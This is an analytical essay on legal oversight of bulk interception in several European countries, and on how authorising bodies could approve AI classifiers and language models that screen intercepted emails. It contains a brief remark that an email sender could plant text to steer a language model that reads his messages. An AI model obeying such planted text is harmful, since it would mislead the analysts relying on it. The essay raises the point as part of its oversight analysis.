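In Sweden, a specialised Foreign Intelligence Court authorises interception. The signals intelligence agency applies to the court for each mission and specifies the bearers and the search terms, or categories of search terms, that it wants to use. A permit lasts up to six months. A privacy representative takes part in the hearings for the public in general, but cannot act for any individual. In an emergency, the agency may grant itself a permit. It must report this to the court at once, and the court can then change or revoke the permit.

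Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the foreign intelligence service's surveillance of foreigners abroad violated the constitution. Germany then created the Independent Control Council, which since 2022 has checked orders for this surveillance before the service carries them out. The six members of the council's judicial arm come from the federal courts and the federal prosecution service.

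A separate and older commission approves interception of traffic between Germany and other countries. In October 2024 the constitutional court ruled against the part of that system that covers cyber threats, partly because the commission's honorary members could not provide the court-like control that the constitution requires. The court gave parliament until 31 December 2026 to replace the provision.

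### What the Dutch commission refuses

In the Netherlands, a minister approves each use of a special power, and the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), an independent review commission, then gives a binding ruling before the intelligence service can act. Two of the TIB's three members have broad judicial experience and the third is a technical expert. They check whether the request is necessary and proportionate, whether a less intrusive power would do, whether the operation is as targeted as possible, and whether the request meets the formal requirements.

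In its annual report for 2025, the TIB counted 4,615 requests and found 206 of them (4.5%) unlawful, up from 3.6% in 2024. In nearly 70% of these cases, the services submitted an amended request and the commission approved it. About 60 requests, or 1.3% of the total, were never approved. These figures cover all special powers, including hacking and telephone taps, so they are not a refusal rate for bulk interception.

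Such a low refusal rate could reflect careful applications or lenient reviewers, but the reasons for the refusals suggest that the reviewers are not especially lenient. More than half involved a lack of proportionality, often where the services wanted to target people or companies that they did not consider a threat but that might have information about someone who was. The TIB attributed over a quarter of refusals at the civilian service, and about 15% at the military one, to avoidable errors such as missing information.

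The commission refused one request from the military service to hack a system because the application did not describe the specific technical risks, which the commission knew existed. It ruled that neither the minister nor the commission could make an informed judgment on proportionality without that description. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that left its AI model's known error rate out of an application.

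The TIB is more sceptical of cable interception than Anderson was of British bulk powers. In 2025 the Dutch services intercepted from more access points, collected more data and assigned more people to analyse it. The commission understood why they found the method useful, but still saw little concrete, relevant yield. In some investigations the results were roughly comparable with those of a targeted hack. In others interception seemed to produce no results, while different methods moved the investigation forward. The Dutch programme is much younger than the British one, having intercepted cable traffic for intelligence investigations only since 2023, so its results do not refute Anderson. Permissions usually last three months, and the commission weighs the disappointing yield when the services ask for an extension, which it could not do if it gave only a single approval at the outset.

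Dutch law is moving away from prior review in some respects. A Temporary Act has applied since July 2024, mainly to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. It removed the commission's advance approval of certain powers and gave a second overseer, the CTIVD, binding control during some operations. Where the Act applies, the services can explore cables to see what is worth intercepting without having to justify each channel, and this exploration became broader in 2025. The commission therefore gets less information about routes at the stage when the Strasbourg Court wanted an authorising body to have it.

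A larger reform would merge the two overseers. Early in 2026 the government appeared to have decided to do this under a new intelligence act expected in the summer of 2028, but the design was unclear. Both bodies want the merger. A single overseer could use what it learned from monitoring an operation to decide whether to renew it. But it would also be reviewing operations it had approved, so the new act would need to keep approval and review somewhat separate.

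### France's "algorithm" power

The closest existing parallel to authorising an AI model comes from France. In July 2015 its parliament allowed intelligence services, as an experiment, to use software that searches communications data on telecoms operators' networks for behaviour that may be a faint sign of a threat. The law calls this the algorithm technique, and parliament made it permanent in 2021.

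*Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), a summary by the French Senate's law committee, describes how the scheme keeps the service that wants the results away from the data. Only the specialised intelligence services may ask for an algorithm. A separate body under the prime minister, the GIC, runs it on criteria fixed in advance. When the software finds a match, it produces an anonymous alert, and the service must make a separate request to see the data behind the alert and identify the person. To tap that person's phone, it must apply again in the ordinary way.

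The prime minister authorises each algorithm and each lifting of anonymity after an opinion from the CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees surveillance techniques. In a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 84* (2025), the commission's president, Vincent Mazauric, told members of the lower house that the service presents the algorithm's design, purpose and reasoning, and that the commission questions the service before deliberating. An algorithm can be so broad that it threatens too many people's freedom, or so narrow that it may not be necessary. Mazauric asked whether it would be worth running one that produced a single alert every six months.

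It is debatable whether this counts as authorisation by an independent body in the Strasbourg sense. The prime minister formally makes the decision, but since 2021 a prime minister who overrides the commission's negative opinion cannot put the measure into effect until the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, has ruled on it. The commission can therefore bring the question before a judge by objecting, which in practice is fairly close to the British arrangement. If the commission agrees to the measure, no judge reviews the algorithm at this stage.

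Mazauric insisted that the technique is not mass surveillance, because it compares certain behavioural signals with a defined population, not with everybody. That may fairly describe what an algorithm looks for, but to find a pattern in network traffic, software has to process the data of people who do not fit it. The Strasbourg safeguards cover communications data as well as content, and the EU Court of Justice has also set conditions for this kind of analysis.

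### How the French power has grown and shrunk

The algorithms were initially used only to prevent terrorism. Parliament later allowed their use for national defence and countering foreign interference until July 2028. In 2021 it also let the algorithms process URLs, the full addresses of web pages and other online resources. A URL is partly routing information, like other communications data, but it can also reveal what somebody has read or typed into a search engine.

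In 2025 parliament voted to extend the technique to organised crime. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, argued in *Contribution extérieure* (2025), its submission to the Constitutional Council, that this and several other provisions of the same law were unconstitutional. On 12 June 2025 the Council struck down the extension. It also struck down the 2021 rule on URLs, which nobody had referred to it at the time, because the law did not sufficiently control large-scale analysis of data that could reveal the content of communications. Mazauric said the services had never used the URL power, and he thought this had influenced the judges' reasoning.

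The government tried again with a military planning bill in April 2026. The Sénat committee said in May that the bill restored the use of URLs in three situations: the address leads to material connected with the threat, such as a terrorist group's website; there are serious reasons to think that people use the resource for the threat, as when search terms are revealing; or its technical features point to a targeted threat, such as a known method of cyberattack. The bill also added the gravest forms of organised crime, including drug and arms trafficking, until July 2029.

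These definitions are more precise than the old rule. They limit what the software may look for, though it would presumably still have to check many innocent addresses to find the ones that match. Parliament's intelligence delegation considered it technically unrealistic to separate the parts of a URL that reveal content from those that only route traffic.

The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) records that the lower house adopted the final text on 1 July. After a Constitutional Council decision, the bill became *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), published in the state gazette, the *Journal officiel de la République française*, on 18 August. The May version is good evidence of the powers the government wanted and the safeguards it was prepared to offer, but not a guide to the rules now in force.

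The number of algorithms has stayed small. Mazauric said in September 2025 that the authorities had authorised six and were running five. By June 2026 all six were in service, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026). A commission can deliberate at length over six algorithms in a decade. Even so, Mazauric warned that his staff were nearing their limit, with 14 case officers for about 100,000 surveillance requests a year. An agency that wanted dozens of models and updated them every month would need a much larger authorising body.

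### What an application for an AI model could state

No Strasbourg judgment specifies what an agency must disclose when it asks to use an AI model on intercepted traffic. The analysis below therefore goes beyond existing law. It starts from the Court's requirements on purpose and routes, and adds what an authorising body would need to judge necessity and proportionality.

Suppose that an agency wants a model to read emails and find attempts to buy missile components in breach of an arms embargo. The Lagos shipping agent's email to Montreal would be among those it reads. The application might contain the following, with invented figures:

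| Item | What the agency would state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find attempts to buy missile guidance components in breach of one named embargo |
| Data | The text and communications data of emails in English and French on two cable routes; about 10 million emails a day |
| Model | The supplier and exact version, the kinds of data used to train it, and who is able to change it |
| Output | A score between 0 and 1 for each email; no summary, and no profile of the sender |
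| Tested errors | The model found 400 of 500 relevant test emails and wrongly flagged 10 of 50,000 irrelevant ones; separate results for each language |
| Threshold | A score of 0.95, expected to flag about 2,000 emails a day |
| Human steps | An analyst reads each flagged email in full and records a reason before anyone searches for the sender's other messages |
| Duration and limit | Three months; the agency must return sooner if the model flags more than 4,000 emails a day |

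The purpose and the routes come from the judgment. The application should also state the threshold, because it determines how many people the system exposes to an analyst. The human steps matter because using a score to pass an email to an analyst is much less intrusive than using it to add the sender to a watchlist.

The error figures would deserve the hardest questions, because ten mistakes in 50,000 emails are too few for a reliable forecast. Statistical uncertainty alone would make anything from roughly 1,000 to 3,700 wrongly flagged emails a day plausible, even if the test emails resembled the real traffic. They may not resemble it, since an agency has few genuine examples of illegal missile purchases and the next buyer may write quite differently from the last. A technical member, like the one on the Dutch commission, could ask where the examples came from and whether the agency had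 tried the model on a small sample of live traffic. Such a trial would itself intrude on people's privacy and need permission.

The scale at which a model works justifies asking more of it than of an analyst, though one could reasonably object that nobody measures an analyst's error rate. An analyst reads a limited number of messages that a query has already selected, while the model in the example reads 10 million emails a day and repeats the same mistake every time. Testing is also necessary because overseers can't check a learned model by reading its rules, as they could with older systems. The French commission can ask a service to explain an algorithm's reasoning, but the service may have no comparable explanation for a learned model, and the model's measured behaviour is then the best evidence available.

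### Which changes should need fresh approval?

The authorising body approves a model as it stands on one day, and the agency may have changed it a month later. French lawmakers have disagreed over a version of this problem. The lower house wanted requests to renew an algorithm's authorisation to go through the full first-time procedure if the design parameters were no longer strictly identical and had changed significantly. The Sénat committee deleted this rule in May 2026 because it thought the wording would cause confusion and wanted services to be able to make minor changes quickly. In exchange, it proposed giving the CNCTR seven days to examine every renewal, instead of the 72 hours in the bill.

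Both chambers had a point. Without a definition of "significant", services and overseers could argue over every adjustment. But under the committee's version, a heavily altered algorithm could get a seven-day review, while a new one would get 30 days, or 45 if it used URLs. Services would therefore have a reason to present a new detector as a revision of an old one.

The word "parameters" is also ambiguous when applied to AI. In the French debate it means criteria that officials have chosen, perhaps only a handful, but in machine learning it means a model's learned numerical settings, and retraining can change nearly all of them. A rule that required fresh approval whenever any parameter changed would apply to every retraining, however trivial its effects. A better rule would require fresh approval only if the change undermines the answers on which the authorising body relied. The suggestions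 below apply that idea and are, again, analysis.

A new purpose, a new kind of data or a new kind of output should always need fresh approval. If the agency wanted to use the embargo model to look for drug traffickers, process phone call audio or summarise emails, the original proportionality assessment would no longer cover what the model did. The French Constitutional Council reasoned similarly about URLs, because adding them changed what the analysis could reveal about people.

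Lowering the threshold should also need approval, even though the model doesn't change. A move from 0.95 to 0.90 might double the number of people whose emails an analyst reads, or multiply it by ten, and the agency could make the change in seconds. Raising the threshold exposes fewer people but misses more relevant emails, so it would be enough to notify the supervisor and revisit the model's usefulness at renewal.

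Retraining is harder to classify. The agency may retrain a model just to keep up with new slang, and most scores may barely change. The authorising body could set limits in advance, for instance on the rate of wrong flags in each language, and let a retrained version go live if it stays within them on test data the agency has not used for training. The supervisor would receive the results. If the new version exceeded a limit, the agency would have to apply again. A team that tests against the same emails every month will gradually learn how to pass, so somebody outside the team should hold the test data and replace it from time to time.

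The agency should be more suspicious of a supplier's update than of its own retraining, because it may not know what the supplier has changed. Its contract could let it keep the current version unchanged until it has tested the next one. If the supplier will not explain a change that affects the scores, the agency should treat the result as a new model. It should only have to record a security patch that leaves every test score the same.

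Performance can also deteriorate even if the model is unchanged, because the traffic it analyses changes. Rules about modifications would not cover this, so approval has to expire. France's original scheme is a useful precedent. The first authorisation of an algorithm lasted two months, and a renewal request had to report how many identifiers the software had flagged and assess how relevant those alerts were. Renewal for an AI model could require the same information and a fresh test of its errors.

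An overseer will find it harder to refuse renewal of a system on which an agency already depends, so the most demanding questions belong at the first application. In 2025, for example, the TIB foresaw that it would have to find it unlawful to extend a years-old operation under the Temporary Act. It suggested that the service apply under the ordinary intelligence act instead, and approved that request at once. The commission wanted to avoid an interruption at a dangerous time, and the law it applied was valid.

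### The cost in time

Governments argue that requiring detail in authorisations makes interception slower and less useful. The British government objected that naming bearers was impractical, and both it and the Dutch government told the Strasbourg Court that having to justify search terms in the authorisation would seriously restrict the effectiveness of bulk interception. The argument is stronger for AI in cyber defence, because attackers can change methods overnight and a detector that waits a month for approval may recognise only outdated ones.

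Dutch experience offers some support for this. Since ministers gained the right to appeal against decisions under the Temporary Act, the TIB has had to write much longer rulings, which has delayed some operations. In one appeal, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, annulled a refusal in May 2025 because the TIB had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the service would reduce the data. The case also suggests that a precise application can save time, since an account of the filtering that everyone understood the same way might have avoided the dispute.

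Prior review need not be slow, though. The TIB deals with about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's approval, and the services used the urgent procedure in only 2.9% of cases in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. Most of these requests don't concern complex new software, which would take longer to review. But the French government's bill proposed giving the commission up to 45 days, instead of 72 hours, to examine a new algorithm. The government still wanted to use the technique against terrorism and cyberattacks, so it evidently thought it could accept the delay.

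In an emergency, the Dutch procedure lets a minister give oral permission and the intelligence service begin at once. The written request must follow without delay, and if the commission then finds the permission unlawful, the service may have to destroy everything it has collected. An emergency rule for AI models would also have to require the destruction of scores, alerts and any reports based on them. Otherwise, the agency could delete an email but keep the model's conclusion about its author.

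## Selectors, search queries and AI models that choose what to keep

Once an authorising body has approved the routes, the agency must decide what to pick out of their traffic. The European Court of Human Rights called the use of selectors, especially strong selectors, "one of the most important steps" in bulk interception, because an agency may begin to target an individual at this point. Selectors and queries also determine which messages an analyst can open.

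The old British system applied much of its control too late. A minister's certificate described the material analysts could take from the index, but the selectors and queries had already determined what the index contained. The minister signed the warrant without learning what kinds of search term the agency would use, so nobody could judge at that point whether those terms were necessary and proportionate.

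### Why the Court did not require a full list

The British government told the Court that GCHQ's systems necessarily held many thousands of selectors, which sometimes had to change rapidly to keep up with an investigation. It argued that requiring a judge to approve each one in advance would fundamentally alter the agency's ability to discover and repel threats. The Dutch government added that agencies cannot explain their search terms at the outset because they are often very uncertain where a threat will come from. It argued that oversight afterwards was enough. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance in Britain, had already called it "entirely unrealistic" to include selectors in a warrant.

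The governments were right that a warrant cannot list every search term in advance. If the Lagos shipping agent opens a new email account on Tuesday, a warrant signed in the spring will not include it. But this is a weak objection to describing the kinds of search term an agency will use, which Sweden was already doing. The Court cited the Swedish system when it set out its compromise.

The court accepted that an agency may not be able to list every selector in the authorisation, partly because selectors may be technical combinations of numbers or letters. The authorisation must "at the very least" identify the types or categories. For strong selectors linked to identifiable individuals, the agency must also justify each one as necessary and proportionate and record the justification scrupulously. Someone must verify that justification separately and objectively before the agency uses the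 selector, but that person may work for the same agency. The applicants had asked for independent approval of search terms, which the court did not require.

Swedish law is stricter about the reason for using such a selector. The European Court of Human Rights explained in the Swedish judgment that the signals intelligence agency may use a search term directly relating to a specific person only if this is of "exceptional importance" for its work. The documents accompanying the bill gave the example of a national crisis in which an IT attack hits vital systems and the authorities must identify the attackers at once. The Court did not make "exceptional importance" a general requirement.

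To add a selector, a GCHQ analyst had to choose text from a drop-down menu and then explain in her own words why the search was necessary and proportionate. For a strong selector, she had to say why she wanted the target's communications, how the selector related to the way the target communicated, and why the search would not intrude too much on other people. The commissioner who inspected these statements wrote in his annual report for 2016 that he "was impressed by the quality" of them. The Court still found the system deficient because nobody had to check an analyst's reasons before she used a strong selector against an identifiable person. In a later case, brought by people living outside the United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights (2023) repeated its findings on categories and on internal approval.

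### Britain substitutes purposes for categories

The British government fixed the lack of internal approval more convincingly than the lack of categories. In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), it argued that the "operational purposes" stated in every bulk warrant were enough to satisfy the Court. Officials were reviewing those purposes in light of the judgment.

A purpose is a poor substitute for a category of selectors. If a purpose were "preventing the spread of missile technology", for example, a Judicial Commissioner could not tell from it whether the agency planned to search by email address, component name or nationality. Under the government's *Interception of communications code of practice*, each purpose must at least be more detailed than the broad statutory grounds, such as national security. But most bulk interception warrants are expected to specify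 every purpose on the agencies' central list, so the purposes can't help a commissioner much in distinguishing between those warrants.

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, nevertheless ended its supervision of Britain's response in December 2024. The Council of Europe's announcement, *United Kingdom*, describes a new check on strong selectors, in which an "approver" must confirm that it is necessary and proportionate for an analyst to target an identifiable individual who has not previously been approved. Under that wording, a second address for the same person may not need fresh approval, although the Court had required a check on "every such selector". The committee's decision is not a court ruling and would not prevent someone from challenging either arrangement in a new case.

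Inspectors provide some further control. IPCO's *Bulk powers* reports that the oversight body decided to examine the agencies' search criteria in detail during its inspections from 2020. This works best if inspectors can read the criteria.

### One intelligence interest in four forms

Take the embargo on missile guidance components again, and suppose that the Lagos shipping agent is one of the buyers. The agency could express its interest in four ways, all with invented details:

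- **An email address.** The agency already suspects the agent and puts his address on its list.
- **A complex query.** The system keeps emails in English or French between a freight company in West Africa and an electronics firm in Canada, if they contain one of twelve component names and have an encrypted attachment.
- **A trained classifier.** Staff have trained the embargo model on examples of relevant and irrelevant emails, and the system keeps new emails that score at least 0.95.
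- **A plain-language instruction.** An analyst tells a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, to keep any email in which someone seems to be arranging to buy missile guidance components in breach of the embargo, and to ignore the lawful trade in aircraft parts.

| | Email address | Complex query | Classifier | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can read | The address and the analyst's reason for adding it | Every criterion | The task, the training examples and the threshold, but no list of criteria | The whole instruction, but not how the model will apply it |
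| Whether it singles out a person | Yes | Not by name, but a narrow combination may fit only one person | Not by design, but it may have learned to react to particular people | Only if the wording names or describes someone |
| What the agency can log | The address, who added it and every match | Each version of the query and the criteria that each email met | The model version, the threshold and every score | The instruction, the model version, everything else supplied to the model and every answer |
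| What the agency can justify in advance | Its interest in this person and his link to the address | Each criterion | The task, the threshold and the results of tests | The task, the wording and the results of tests |

An email address is the easiest selector to check because the agency is claiming only that a particular person uses the account. If that claim is wrong, GCHQ's rules require prompt action to remove the selector.

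An outsider can also challenge a complex query. She might ask why it covers Canada, or point out that one of the twelve components is also common in camera drones. If the Lagos email is in the results, she can list the criteria it met. The query names nobody, but if only one freight company in the region deals with Canadian electronics firms, it works much like a strong selector for that company's staff.

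With the classifier, an inspector can see that the Lagos email scored 0.97 and can run the same version again to confirm the score, but she can't find the rule that produced it. Software can only approximately identify the words that influenced the score most. The model may also have learned unintended patterns. If 60 of the 500 relevant training emails came from one known smuggler, it may have learned to react to his company's name or his sign-off, and may flag innocent people who correspond with him. The classifier would then work much like a strong selector, even though nobody had entered one.

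The instruction is the easiest of the four to read, but this is slightly misleading. An official could approve it in a minute, but its effect depends on what the model treats as "seeming to arrange" a purchase, which nobody has written down. The criteria the model applies can also change with context. An email that asks for "the gyros by Friday" may look harmless alone but suspicious if the model is also given the sender's earlier messages or a news report about smuggling. Some systems add randomness, so the same email can get different answers on two runs. A sender who suspects that a model is reading his emails could also include text designed to steer it.

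The agency could ask the language model to explain each choice. The explanation might help an analyst see what to look for in the email, but it is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. It can't replace the reasons an analyst gives for adding a selector.

### Where the legal categories stop fitting

The judgment describes a system in which an analyst may examine only messages that matched a strong selector or a complex query. The Court wanted categories in the authorisation because selectors and query terms determine which messages an analyst can examine. A classifier that determines this raises the same concern, even though it is neither a selector nor a query. A government might argue that the rules on selectors therefore don't apply to classifiers, but this argument is weak because it would let an agency avoid the safeguard by replacing its list with a model.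 No court has yet ruled on the point.

Swedish law allows automated interception from cables only for signals identified through selectors, and these selectors must limit the intrusion on privacy as far as possible. To use a learned model at this stage, an agency would have to persuade the Foreign Intelligence Court that the model counts as a selector and meets that condition.

Even if the law treats a model as a selector, it is hard to say what category it belongs to. An authorising body can learn something about how the agency will search from categories such as "email addresses of suspected arms buyers" or "names of controlled components", but "models that detect arms buying" only repeats the purpose of the search. The British approach could accommodate such a model without change, which is a reason to doubt that the approach gives the authorising body enough information.

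The rule on strong selectors has a different problem. It applies when somebody enters an identifier, but a model can pick the Lagos agent out of millions of senders without anyone entering his name or address. On a strict reading, the agency needs no internal approval until an analyst adds his address to the list, and by then the model has scored his emails and the analyst has probably read some of them. A language model could also identify someone whom no single message names, for instance by connecting "our friend at the port" in one email with a job title in another. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that intervened in the British case, warned the Court that machine learning made large collections of data more invasive because algorithms could draw inferences from them.

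British law has a similar gap for people in the country. Officials generally need a targeted examination warrant to select the content of intercepted messages using criteria "referable to an individual" known to be in the British Islands. If the embargo classifier flags an email from a woman in Leeds, the agency could say that its criteria referred to missile components, not to her. It could say the same about a complex query, but an inspector could test that claim against the query's written conditions.

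The rules on journalism offer a better starting point. Since 2024 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has had to approve search criteria in advance if their purpose is to find confidential journalistic material or its source, or if they are highly likely to do so even when that isn't the purpose. A reporter investigating missile smuggling would mention the same components, companies and embargo as the smugglers, so the classifier might well flag her emails. If tests showed that this was highly likely, the agency should have to get the commissioner's approval before using the model.

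A similar rule for individuals could apply whenever a model was highly likely to single out an identifiable person. The agency would then have to find out what its model does in practice, instead of relying on the fact that nobody typed in a name.

In its case law on air passengers, the EU Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria without human review. The Strasbourg Court has not adopted that rule for bulk interception.

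### What could take the place of a selector?

No Strasbourg judgment prescribes an equivalent of a selector for AI models. Each of the proposals below would leave part of the problem unsolved.

Approving a model's task and threshold would come closest to approving a category of selectors. The authorising body would know what the agency was looking for and the cut-off it had set. But the task describes only what the agency hopes the model will do, and the effect of a threshold depends on the model. A cut-off of 0.95 may flag 2,000 emails a day with one model and 200,000 with another, and a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that an email is relevant unless someone has checked the scores against known cases. A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to approve. The agency could ask it for a score out of 100, but would have to test whether those scores were reliable.

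Agencies and overseers can disagree about categories even when these are much easier to describe than what an AI model selects. In its annual report for 2024, the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office said it had raised concerns about how the intelligence agencies defined categories in draft applications to hold bulk personal datasets in which people supposedly had little or no expectation of privacy. An overseer can at least ask what a dataset contains, but she would learn very little from examining the contents of a model.

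A sensible authorising body would also ask whether the agency needs a model at all. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions from the Technology Advisory Panel of the oversight body IPCO, asks why a rules-based approach would not be suitable and who may change a model's parameters. The aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, but its question about rules-based approaches is a good one. If the complex query finds 380 of 500 relevant test emails and the classifier finds 400, the agency should probably use the query, provided that it does not flag many more innocent people. A language model could help draft the query for an official to read and approve. However, the query may miss a careful smuggler who avoids all twelve component names, and catching such smugglers is the main reason for wanting a model.

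Tests on sample data could reveal criteria that nobody wrote down. For example, the agency could run 10,000 lawful freight emails through the classifier, change "Rotterdam" to "Lagos" in each one, and run them again. If the number of flagged emails rose from 4 to 60, the classifier would be treating the city as a sign of guilt, and the agency would have to justify that or correct it. It could test names, languages and religious greetings the same way. The results would give the authorising body better evidence than a description of the classifier's task.

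However, a test like this finds only the patterns that somebody thought to look for. Good average results can hide poor ones for a small group, and a language model may behave differently if it receives more context in operation than in the test. Realistic tests may also need genuine intercepted emails, and using them intrudes on privacy.

A draft British code on bulk personal datasets suggested that using data to build and test machine-learning models might be relevant when deciding whether people had a low expectation of privacy. IPCO, the oversight body, agreed that the intended use was relevant but said that, depending on the model's purpose, it might suggest that the expectation was not low. A dataset that seems innocuous in a filing system may be much more sensitive when used to train a model that identifies suspects.

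Requiring individual approval once a model's output identifies a person would be the closest match to the Court's rule on strong selectors. A second official would check the case before the agency searched for the person's other messages or put his address on its list. France already has a similar rule for communications data, under which an intelligence service must make a separate request to identify the person behind an algorithm's anonymous alert. The requirement would have to cover outputs that make a person identifiable without naming him, such as "the sender of email 48213", whom the agency could look up in seconds.

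This approval would come late, after the model had processed the person's email and perhaps after an analyst had read it. Moving it earlier would require a large number of checks. If the classifier flagged 2,000 emails a day from 2,000 different senders, and each check took two minutes, the checks would take about 67 hours a day, or full-time work for about nine officials. IPCO (2025) says one of its main interests in AI is how it may increase the number of people public authorities can investigate. An overworked approver might accept every high score. An official who saw only the score and the model's summary would be repeating the model's judgment, which is hardly the "separate and objective verification" that the Court required. The official would need to read the email and the analyst's own reasons.

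The most workable arrangement is probably to let an analyst read a flagged email under the general authorisation, as she can with the results of a complex query, but to require individual approval before the agency takes any further action concerning the person. Analysts would still read many people's emails without anyone having approved the intrusion on each person, so the authorising body should consider how many emails would be flagged when it approves the threshold.

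Janjeva and colleagues note that agencies may analyse data to identify other sources, which they then target for collection. An agency could automate this by letting the classifier add the address of every high-scoring sender to the list of strong selectors. This shortcut would be dangerous, but existing law already covers it, because the Court's rule applies no matter who or what suggested the selector. If the system proposes the Lagos agent's address because his email scored 0.97, an official must still explain why the agency should collect his other emails, and another official must check that explanation before the search begins.

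## Automated screening under EU law and the arithmetic of false alarms

The Strasbourg Court has set no specific rules for software that examines everyone's data before an analyst sees any of it. The EU Court of Justice has done so in three rulings, one on communications data and two on air passengers' booking records. The rulings cover when a state may use such screening, how officials must choose the criteria, what must happen when the software flags somebody, and whether the software may change its own criteria.

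### Screening everyone's communications data

The ruling on communications data, *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (October 2020), concerned French and Belgian surveillance laws, including the French "algorithm" power. The judges considered this kind of screening a particularly serious interference with privacy because the software checks the records of every network user, whether or not anything connects them with terrorism.

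They nevertheless allowed it on conditions, set out in paragraphs 177 to 182 of the judgment. The state must face a serious threat to its national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The screening may last only as long as strictly necessary. A court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the decision to use screening and check that the threat exists and the safeguards are in place.

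National security has a fairly narrow meaning here. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the later of the two air passenger cases, the Court repeated that national security concerns activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, and distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of serious crime. The French government's 2026 plan to use algorithms against drug and arms trafficking is hard to reconcile with that distinction, unless the government can show that a particular network threatens the state.

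The time limit is less strict. A government may extend it if the threat persists, so a country with a long-lasting terrorist threat could keep renewing the screening.

The Court also required the software's criteria to be specific and reliable enough to identify people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorist offences. The criteria must not discriminate. A state may not, for example, treat a person's religion or political opinions as a sign of terrorism regardless of what the person has done. Officials must regularly check that the criteria are still reliable and up to date.

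Finally, a human must re-examine each hit before the authorities take any measure against the individual, such as collecting her location data in real time. The Court required this because automated analysis always involves some margin of error. A hit is therefore a reason to look more closely at somebody, but the authorities need further grounds before they act against her.

### Criteria fixed in advance

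The Court had developed most of these rules in a case about air travel. A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking, with details such as names, itinerary, payment and baggage. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court examined a draft agreement to send these records to Canada, where software would compare every passenger with "pre-established models and criteria" before the aircraft landed. It held that the extent of the interference essentially depends on those models and criteria and on the databases that the software consults. On this view, a court also has to assess the software's design. The French government and the European Commission both conceded at the hearing that such analysis produces errors.

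*Ligue des droits humains* concerned the EU's own system. Under a 2016 directive, each member state has a passenger information unit that screens travellers before they arrive or depart. Its software compares passenger records with databases of wanted people and objects, or with pre-determined criteria. A member of staff reviews any match and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority.

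The European Commission (2020) gave examples of such criteria in a working document on the directive. A passenger might have booked through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, chosen a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, or packed far too much luggage for a short stay. After arresting several drug smugglers, one unit wrote criteria that led it to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

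The Court accepted criteria of this kind but required them to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. If an expensive detour counts against a traveller, for instance, her employer having an office at the stopover might count in her favour. Criteria must also avoid indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded rule is unlawful if it puts members of an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage. Units must review their criteria regularly and use what they learned from earlier matches to reduce false positives.

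Because the directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined", the Court ruled out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights (paragraph 194). It added in paragraph 195 that AI can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program produced a match. A reviewer could then not check the match properly, and a passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

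Staff who carry out the human review need objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound, and the unit must keep records of both the automated processing and the review. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's. The Strasbourg Court requires less of an analyst who opens a flagged email.

Campaigners had wanted the Court to strike the directive down. European Digital Rights, a network of campaigning organisations, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the judges had found it compatible with the EU Charter. Forget (2025), in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, described the Court as a "bulwark" that imposes strict conditions on measures against crime. Both descriptions are fair. The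 Court upheld the directive by reading limits into it that the text did not clearly contain, and national authorities then had to apply those limits.

They have been slow to do so. Nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was still recommending changes, in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). According to a notice from Malta's regulator, *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), the board saw an urgent need to amend national laws.

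### What "five out of six" measures

In paragraph 106 of *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court gave a rare official error figure for a mass screening system. In 2018 and 2019, the automated matches proved incorrect for "at least five out of six" of the people identified.

The figure comes from the European Commission's working document. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed 0.11% on to the authorities, so reviewers dropped about 81% of the people flagged. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% and the units passed on 0.04%, so reviewers dropped about 84%. The Court's "at least" five in six (about 83%) is therefore slightly too high for 2019, but the difference doesn't affect its reasoning. For every million passengers in 2019, staff examined the records of about 4,800 people whom they then decided not to report.

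This does not measure how well criteria predict crime. The figures combine matches against criteria with matches against databases, where an error may mean only that an innocent passenger has the same name as a wanted person. The people whom the units passed on to the authorities were not necessarily guilty, since a reviewer had decided only that the authorities should look further. The figures also leave out the criminals whom the software missed.

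The Court accepted that these errors limited the system's usefulness but held that they did not make it unsuitable, because the screening had identified some dangerous passengers. It added that suitability essentially depended on human reviewers doing their job properly. The evidence of success was thin, however. The Commission had presented thirteen case studies, and the EDPB objected in a letter that the Commission had not released enough detail about them to show that the processing was generally necessary and proportionate. The objection is a good one, because a selection of successes cannot show how often the screening fails or how many of the same people the police would have caught anyway.

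### Ten million people and a hundred targets

Even very accurate software can be wrong about most of the people it flags, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets. The software catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These invented figures are generous for a task as difficult as finding terrorists.

The software flags 99 targets. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 10,000. So only about 1% of the flags are correct. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each flag, the review takes about 1,700 hours, close to a year's full-time work for one person.

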